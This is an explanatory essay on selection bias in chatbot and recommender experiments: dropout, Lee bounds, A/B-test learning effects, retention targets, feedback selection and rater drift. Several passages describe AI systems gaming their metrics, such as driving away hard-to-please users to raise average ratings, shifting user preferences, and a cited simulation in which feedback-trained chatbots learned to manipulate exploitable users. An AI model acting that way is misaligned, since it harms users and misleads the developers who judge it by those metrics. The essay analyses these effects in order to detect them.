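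The share of people choosing a human was nearly equal across the groups at the start, so the fall in that share is easier to interpret than the rise in the share choosing AI. The fall was 8.8 points larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group. This supports the researchers' view that personal conversations made people less likely to choose a human, at least among those who completed enough of the trial to be counted. The fall in the open-ended group was not clearly different from the fall in the non-personal group.

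### What adjusting for the starting preference repairs

At the end of the trial, the personal group was 24.2 points more likely to choose AI than the non-personal group. Subtracting the starting gap leaves 12.8 points, roughly three times its standard error.

Shi and colleagues instead used a regression that predicts the final choice from the assigned topic and the initial choice. They found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. A regression usually removes only part of a starting gap. For example, if choosing AI on day 1 raises the chance of choosing it on day 28 by 50 points, a simple linear version removes half of the 11.4-point starting gap and leaves an effect of 18.5 points.

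Whether the regression or simple subtraction is the better correction depends on what caused the gap. If the gap was a chance fluctuation in people's answers, part of it would have disappeared anyway, so the regression correctly removes only part of it. If dropout left the personal group with people who have a lasting interest in AI, the whole gap would have persisted, and simple subtraction is more accurate. If the treatment had already affected the first answers, both methods remove some of the treatment's effect.

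Neither correction deals with people who leave because of how the conversations went. Suppose 100 people in the personal group don't choose AI at first, and the conversations lead 20 of them to switch. If those 20 stay and half of the other 80 leave, the switching rate among the remaining 60 will be 33% instead of 20%. Adjusting for initial preference can't correct this, because all 100 gave the same answer at the start.

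### Lee bounds

When researchers can't tell who left, they can still calculate how much the missing people could affect the result. A common method is Lee bounds, named after the economist who published it in 2009. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the method estimates the effect on people who would have stayed in the study whichever group they were in.

Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chatbot and 1,000 to a control group. At the end, 600 people remain in the chatbot group, and 270 of them (45%) prefer AI. In the control group, 500 remain, and 150 of them (30%) prefer AI. A naive comparison of those who remain gives an effect of 15 percentage points.

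If the chatbot can persuade people to stay but never drives anyone away, about 500 of the remaining chatbot users would have stayed in either group. The other 100 stayed only because of the chatbot and have no counterpart among the remaining controls. Nobody knows which 100 they are, so the analyst removes them in the two most extreme ways:

- If all 100 prefer AI, removing them leaves 170 out of 500, or 34%, and the effect is 4 points.
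- If none of them do, removing them leaves 270 out of 500, or 54%, and the effect is 24 points.

The effect on people who would have stayed in either version of the study is therefore between 4 and 24 points, before allowing for chance. Because the groups are small, allowing for chance pushes the lower bound below zero. The bounds also exclude the half of assigned people who would have quit at least one version.

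*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on using AI at work, shows how much missing results can change a conclusion. A larger share of the control group produced usable results, so the researchers trimmed that group by 24% on one task and 29% on another. On the first task, the estimated effect was −4.96 points, with bounds of −7.01 and −3.34, so it was negative regardless of who was missing. On the second, the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90, so the effect could have been negative or positive.

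The method depends heavily on the assumption that the treatment affects staying in only one direction. In the chatbot example, suppose the chatbot kept 150 people who would otherwise have left but drove away 50 who would otherwise have stayed. The numbers remaining would still be 600 and 500, but only 450 people per group would have stayed either way. The effect on these people could be anywhere from about −7 to 38 points.

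The ChatGPT trial probably breaks this assumption. If equal numbers started in each group, Lee bounds would remove 27 people from the non-personal group to match the 310 in the personal group. Doing this with the day 1 answers gives an "effect" of 10 to 18 points, even though the conversations had not yet had time to change anyone. Chance could account for some of this, but the lower figure is nearly three standard errors from zero. Calculating Lee bounds only for the final answers would not reveal the problem.

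One remedy is to apply the one-way assumption separately to people with different characteristics, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* does. An analyst could assume that personal prompts keep people who initially chose AI and drive away those who didn't, then trim each group in the appropriate direction. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) instead replaces the strict one-way assumption with a looser, probabilistic one.

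### When the treatment changes how much people use a product

People who stay in an experiment can still use the product very differently. Fang and colleagues found that daily minutes with ChatGPT differed between conditions, and they controlled for this in some of their analyses. This adjustment can make an effect appear where none exists, even though comparing people with equal use seems fair.

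Suppose half of the text group and half of the voice group are enthusiasts, who score 8 for how much they like confiding in AI, and the rest are sceptics, who score 2. Enthusiasts talk to the chatbot for ten minutes a day whether they use text or voice. Sceptics talk for five minutes by text and ten by voice. Neither version changes anyone's score, so both groups average 5. But among people who talk for ten minutes, the text group averages 8, because it contains only enthusiasts, and the voice group averages 5. Comparing people with equal use would suggest that voice lowers the score by 3 points.

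Excluding light users can bias the comparison in the same way. Requiring at least ten minutes of use would remove every sceptic from the text group and none from the voice group.

Users also partly choose what their conversations contain. In the ChatGPT trial, each standard-deviation increase in how much a person shared problems was associated with 1.9 times the odds of choosing AI at the end. Each standard-deviation increase in how often ChatGPT validated the person's feelings was associated with about twice the odds. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preference, topic and voice, and take these results to mean that emotionally engaging behaviour matters for shifting preferences. They may be right, but they didn't randomise either behaviour. A person who is warming to the idea of confiding in a chatbot will probably share more problems, receive more validation and choose AI later. Randomising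 how much ChatGPT validates people's feelings would be a better test.

### Measuring what users learn

Technology companies have a related problem in their A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product. They want to know whether a version's effect will last, which depends partly on whether users change with exposure. A more noticeable advertisement may get extra clicks at first, then fewer as people learn to ignore it.

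In 2015 Hohnhold and colleagues at Google published a way to measure this, called the cookie-cookie-day method. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes it as the first experimental design made specifically to infer long-term results by comparing cohorts. One random group sees the new version every day. A second group, drawn afresh each day, sees it only that day. On any given day:

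learned effect = long-exposed group's average − newly exposed group's average

If newly exposed people click on 5% of the advertisements and people with eight weeks' exposure click on 4%, the learned effect is −1 percentage point. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so neither the version nor that day's news explains the gap. A chatbot company could measure the learned effect of flattery by giving a flattering version to one random group for eight weeks and to another only on the last day, then asking both groups the same questions. The effect may come from new knowledge or habits rather than a new taste.

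The method's weak point is keeping track of people. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser, and anyone who deletes it looks like a new user. If 30% of the cookies in the long-exposed group are actually new and show no learned effect, while the rest show an effect of −1 point, the method will measure only −0.7 points.

Analysts can restrict the comparison to old cookies, but then dropout can look like learning, as it could in Anthropic's comparison of new and longer-standing Claude users. If the new version drives away people who rarely click, the long-exposed group's average click rate rises even though no one's behaviour has changed. Tracking accounts instead of cookies helps when people delete their cookies, but not when they leave.

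*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* similarly notes that averages over active users can misrepresent a version's total impact when participation changes. For clicks, a simple fix is to keep everyone in the calculation and count absent users as zero. This doesn't work for preferences, because people who leave still have them.

#### Heavy users

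*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that short tests also overrepresent heavy users. Suppose half of a service's users visit daily and the other half visit once every four weeks. A one-week test will include all of the daily users but only a quarter of the occasional ones, so daily users will make up 80% of the people in it. If a new version raises a score by 5 points among daily users and 1 point among occasional users, the test will show an average effect of 4.2 points, when the average across all users is 3.0.

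After four weeks everyone has visited, and the estimate falls to 3.0 only because the occasional users have arrived. An analyst could easily mistake this drop for the novelty wearing off. The paper proposes a correction based on resampling the data.

The cookie-cookie-day method avoids this false decline because it compares people on the same day. But about 97% of this service's visitors on any day would be daily users, so the method would provide almost no information about what occasional users learn.

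#### Newer practice

Microsoft researchers proposed a simpler method in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021). They compare the gap between the treatment and control groups early in an experiment with the gap later on. If the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2, the estimated learned effect is −3. This needs no extra groups, so Microsoft could apply it to many existing experiments. Its main disadvantage is that the gap can change for reasons other than learning. For example, a shopping feature may matter more in December. When the method detects learning, the researchers usually recommend running the experiment longer.

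It is hard to know in advance how much longer an experiment needs to run. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, cites an experiment by the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. It also cites a YouTube test in which more varied home-page recommendations increased the number of people watching at least one video a day, an effect that grew over more than four months. These are effects on use, not necessarily on taste, but they are a good reason not to treat a four-week result as final.

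### Checks for dropout

The first thing to check is attrition, the share of participants each group lost before the final measurement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested warnings that a chatbot is trying to persuade its user, does this well. It counts losses from the last page that all groups shared, because the warnings could not have affected anyone who left earlier. From that point, 6.3% of the control group and just over 8% of each warned group failed to finish, a difference that chance could easily produce.

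The gap was wider in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), where 23% of people assigned to a week of chatbot conversations dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. The researchers attribute this to the extra effort of talking to the chatbot, and add that the difference in dropout doesn't affect the change in loneliness within the chatbot group. That change involves no comparison with the control group, but if people who found the chatbot unhelpful were more likely to quit, the average change among those who stayed would still be too favourable.

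Groups can lose participants at the same rate but lose different kinds of people, so researchers should also compare the starting answers of the people they analyse, group by group. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), a trial on vaccinating children against HPV, found that the odds of providing the main outcome were about half as high in the chatbot groups as in the group that received no message. People who didn't finish were slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start (3.57, against 3.41 for those who did), but their initial intention to vaccinate was similar. This is mildly reassuring, but comparing all finishers with all leavers can miss a case like the ChatGPT trial, where one group may have lost AI enthusiasts and another sceptics.

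Researchers should then analyse everyone they assigned, including people who hardly used the product. In the ChatGPT trial, 413 people completed the four weeks but were excluded from the analysis. Adding back those who answered both surveys would show whether the exclusions affected the result. For people who never answered the last survey, the only method that needs no assumptions is to consider every possible answer, which usually gives a range too wide to be useful. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the effect on everyone assigned could be anywhere from −38 to 52 points.

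The best way to narrow that range is to find the people who left. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, contacted participants again four weeks after the trial, but only those who had finished it. This follow-up can show whether an effect lasts, but not how the leavers differed. Researchers could pick 100 leavers at random from each group and pay them well to answer a single question. If 20% of the leavers in each group in the example preferred AI, the overall shares would be 35% for the chatbot group and 25% for the control group. The effect on everyone assigned would be 10 points rather than 15.

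## When the system itself causes the selection

Dropout can distort an experiment, but it can also be an effect of the system being tested. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's users rate it 8 out of 10 and the other 50 rate it 4, for an average of 6. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 8, although no one's rating has changed and the sum of the ratings has fallen from 600 to 400. An analyst who attributes the rise to selection is right, but still has to find out why the users left. If the developer judges new versions by their average rating, a version that drives unhappy users away will look like an improvement.

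A system can also raise its score by changing people. Carroll and colleagues focus on this incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Krueger and colleagues introduced a vocabulary that covers both changing people and changing which people are counted.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. It can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. It is unwelcome when a developer wants better predictions of what users will click on and the system instead makes users more predictable.

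Krueger and colleagues distinguish several things that people might mean by saying that a system has an incentive to do something:

- The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score.
- It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way.

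A news recommender judged on accuracy has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. Training can hide that incentive by scoring each prediction before the audience has had time to react. Even if training reveals the incentive, the recommender may not act on it, because it may be too hard to learn which articles drive readers away. Hiding the incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour either, since a recommender can still drive readers away by accident.

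The researchers suspected that population-based training could reveal hidden incentives. This method trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with duplicates of the best-scoring 20%, and it usually also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A copy that has made its own audience easier to predict is therefore more likely to be kept.

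They first tried this in a simple game. Cooperating lowered a learner's current reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. The researchers wanted learners to maximize only the current reward, which meant never cooperating. Learners with ordinary training almost never cooperated, but those with population-based training and a large population often did. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the change in training method alone had revealed the incentive.

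### A simulated news service

The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each reader type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often such readers visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. At every step one reader arrives, with a probability proportional to e^g(x). The recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. Two rules then update the reader's type:

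- new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article
- new interest in the top article = old interest + 0.003

After the second rule, the simulation rescales the type's interests so that they can't all grow together.

Under the first rule, readers who like what they see come back more often. If a type's interest in the top article stays at 0.5, 100 visits add 1.5 to its loyalty and make it about 4.5 times as likely to visit as a type whose loyalty hasn't changed. More visits then bring more loyalty, and a single type typically took over the audience within a few hundred steps.

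Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, the audience and its interests shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. This comparison is imperfect because a recommender's accuracy depends partly on how uniform its audience has become.

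They also tested a remedy, context swapping, which rotates recommenders among several copies of the service so that no recommender benefits from an audience it has shaped. This worked well in the simple game, but in the news service it made no significant difference to the shifts under population-based training. The researchers think it doesn't suit this setting because the audiences in different copies diverge, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

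The simulation is good evidence that a training method can speed up changes in users, but it can't show that real feeds cause such changes, because the researchers wrote those effects into its rules. They also made loyalty change ten times as fast as interests, and report that their results hold as long as loyalty changes faster. The results might differ for a service whose users' interests change faster than their loyalty.

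Each simulated user represents a type of user, not an individual. The simulation treats any change in a type's interests as a change in its members, but in real data it could also come from people joining or leaving the type.

The simulation also cannot show which shift was larger, because it measures the two on different scales. It measures the change in the audience by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and the change in interests by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. An audience that goes from ten equally common types to a single type scores about 2.3 on the first measure, and a type whose interests turn through a right angle scores 1 on the second, but this doesn't mean that the audience changed twice as much.

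### Driving people away by accident

A system can lose a group of users even if nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with a simple rule for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group that stays falls as the system's errors for that group rise. Suppose 60% of users want a setting of 1, the rest want −1, and the system uses one setting for everyone. The setting that minimises the average squared error is 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.64 for the majority and 1.44 for the minority. If the share who stay is e^(−squared error), 53% of the majority stay but only 24% of the minority. Unless enough new minority users arrive, the next setting will suit the minority even less.

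The system can cause selection even when the groups start out nearly equal. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups began with the same size and nearly the same accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds the other had almost vanished from the data.

The paper's evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues had online workers copy out tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then say whether they would keep using it. The researchers fed 1,000 responses into their model. Training that gave extra weight to the largest errors raised the median satisfaction of people copying the African-American tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. But the researchers assigned the dialects, and the departures were simulated.

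A remedy also has to address the reason people leave. In simulations for *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), a rule that equalised wrongful rejections kept groups better represented when those rejections drove people out, but different rules worked better when people left for other reasons.

Whether departures do harm depends on where people go. In the opening example, summed satisfaction fell by 200 points because the leavers got nothing. If they had moved to a rival that they rated 7, the total would have risen from 600 to 750. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses several services that each retrain on their current users while users gradually move to whichever service predicts them best. Each group's data never change. In the model, each group generally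 uses a single service once the outcome is stable, and total prediction error never rises in the process. In simulations, adding services lowered total error further, although some groups ended up worse off. An observer who saw only the services' audiences growing apart could easily mistake this sorting for polarisation.

### Retention as a target

A company can discourage a system from driving people away by rewarding it for keeping them. The Decoder, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT. Pinterest trained recommendations to encourage revisits and tested them on about 12 million users per group for two months in 2025. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), the number of people who clicked on something during a revisit within seven days rose by 1.42%. The test compared whole groups, so a version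 that drove people away would have lost their revisits.

A retention rate that covers only current users lacks this protection. If half of a service's users have a 90% chance of staying each month and the other half have a 50% chance, the overall rate is 70%. Once the second half has gone, the rate rises to 90%, even if the service has not improved. A retention target can also reward a system for making people dependent on it.

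Even a randomised test can mislead if it ends before the mix of users has settled. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a recommender with a constant flow of new users. Each period, a user's chance of leaving is:

(1 − recommendation quality) × (1 − personal staying power)

At first, one segment of users gets recommendations of quality 0.75 and another gets 0.25. A new algorithm raises the lower figure to about 0.44 but reduces the higher one to 0.70. Ma's settings imply these results:

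| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users leaving each period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users (old level = 100) | 100 | 100 at the start | 96.5 |

The new algorithm does better on both quality and departures in a short test, but later does worse on both. Its benefits appear quickly, while the well-served segment, which is three times as large, shrinks slowly. The number of users doesn't fall below its old level until the seventh period.

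Ma also proves that if every kind of user keeps arriving at the same rate, average quality and the number of users always rise or fall together in the long run. The opening example, in which the average rose as half the users left, doesn't meet that condition. If the poorly served segment heard bad reports and stopped joining, average quality under the old algorithm would rise from 0.625 to 0.75 while the number of users fell by a quarter. Driving people away can therefore raise the average permanently if it also deters others like them.

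### Who gives chatbots feedback

A system can affect who rates it as well as who uses it. If a share q of its answers are satisfactory, and people rate satisfactory answers at rate r and unsatisfactory ones at rate s, then:

share of ratings that are positive = qr / (qr + (1 − q)s)

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are satisfactory, and users rate 1% of those but 10% of the others. Only 29% of ratings are then positive. If the chatbot learns to apologise so well that annoyed users rate only 5% of its bad answers, the positive share rises to 44%, although the answers are no better.

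Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a chatbot deployment whose raw ratings implied that 34% of answers were good, compared with 83% after correction. The 83% is also an estimate, because nobody knew the true quality of every answer. Their own method groups conversations by topic and uses rough prior knowledge of how often people give each kind of rating. In tests with simulated ratings, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. Without the prior knowledge, the method was off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of q, r and s produce the same ratings. The correction therefore fails if a new version of the chatbot changes how willing people are to rate and the analyst keeps using the old rates.

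The direction of the bias may differ between products. Sharma and colleagues suspect that Claude's users are more likely to rate conversations that were unusually helpful or unusually bad. Users of the coding assistant studied in *Reading Between the Lines* sent about seven times as many extremely negative messages as extremely positive ones.

These differences matter more when ratings also train the system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulations that chatbots could learn to manipulate the users whose feedback was easy to exploit, even when those users were a very small minority.

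Evaluators can instead recruit raters rather than wait for volunteers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation by 23,404 paid participants in the UK and the US, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Recruiting keeps unhappy users from dropping out of the ratings, but paid participants may want different things from a chatbot than its regular users do.

### Randomising the system and counting who remains

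To find out whether its system causes selection, a company can assign versions at random and treat joining, staying and rating as outcomes. Suppose it gives each version to 500 people who are easy to please and 500 who are hard to please, as measured beforehand. Among those who stay, people who are easy to please give either version a rating of 8, and people who are hard to please give it a 4.

| | Old version | New version |
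|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please users who stay | 450 | 475 |
| Hard-to-please users who stay | 400 | 250 |
| Average rating among those who stay | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Summed ratings | 5,200 | 4,800 |

A test that reported only average ratings would favour the new version, but the first two rows show that the new version drove away an extra 150 hard-to-please users. Because the company assigned versions at random, this difference is an effect of the new version, not just something to correct for.

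OpenAI already looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in small randomised tests before a release. Breaking these results down by what users were like before the test would show whether a version suits everyone or only the people who keep using it. To study whether a version changes who gives ratings, the company could also survey a random sample of everyone assigned to each version, including those who have left, and compare their answers with that version's voluntary ratings.

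Joining is harder to randomise, because a company can't assign people it has never met. It could randomly show visitors different versions of the system before they sign up, or launch different versions in randomly chosen regions. Randomising by region would also capture the effect of reputation, which reaches people who never visit the site.

### Better service, changed raters or different raters

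To find out why its ratings rose over a year, a company can keep an unchanged copy of last year's version and ask people to rate answers without telling them which version wrote them. Suppose it collects these averages:

| Who rates | Which version | When | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's raters | Old | Last year | 6.0 |
| Last year's raters | Old | This year | 5.7 |
| This year's raters | Old | This year | 6.4 |
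| This year's raters | New | This year | 7.0 |

The total rise is 1.0. The better service adds 0.6, the difference between the last two rows. Last year's raters have become harsher, which subtracts 0.3, and the switch to different raters adds 0.7. To get these figures, the company would have to ask the same kinds of questions each time and find last year's raters who have since left.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, come close to this design with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They analysed 1.26 million votes between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For a given pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the whole site, the share rose only from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the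 last, because the site kept adding better models, which largely offset the harsher judgements.

Among voters seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. Turnover can't explain that rise, although the site identified voters by network address, and several people may use the same address. Harder questions could explain some of the rise. The researchers didn't have the text of the questions, but the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English ones.

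Later arrivals were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Using chatbots elsewhere may have raised their standards, or they may always have been more demanding.

Chatbot Arena chose which models people saw, so Chen and colleagues could also test whether seeing a strong model made someone's next judgment harsher. It did not, which suggests that standards rose through longer experience rather than through brief contrast with the previous model. This is good evidence that individual people's standards changed, but not that the site caused the change.

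Raters' standards can also fall. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute at least 35–45% of a rise in ratings on an online marketplace to lower standards. Raters there were candid in private feedback, so part of the change may have been in what they were willing to say publicly.

Researchers can correct for such drift using votes on unchanged models. When Chen and colleagues adjusted each model's results using votes on other unchanged models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. This adjustment makes ratings from different months comparable, but it removes the effects of raters changing their preferences and of different people rating together. Separating the two effects still requires repeated ratings from the same people.
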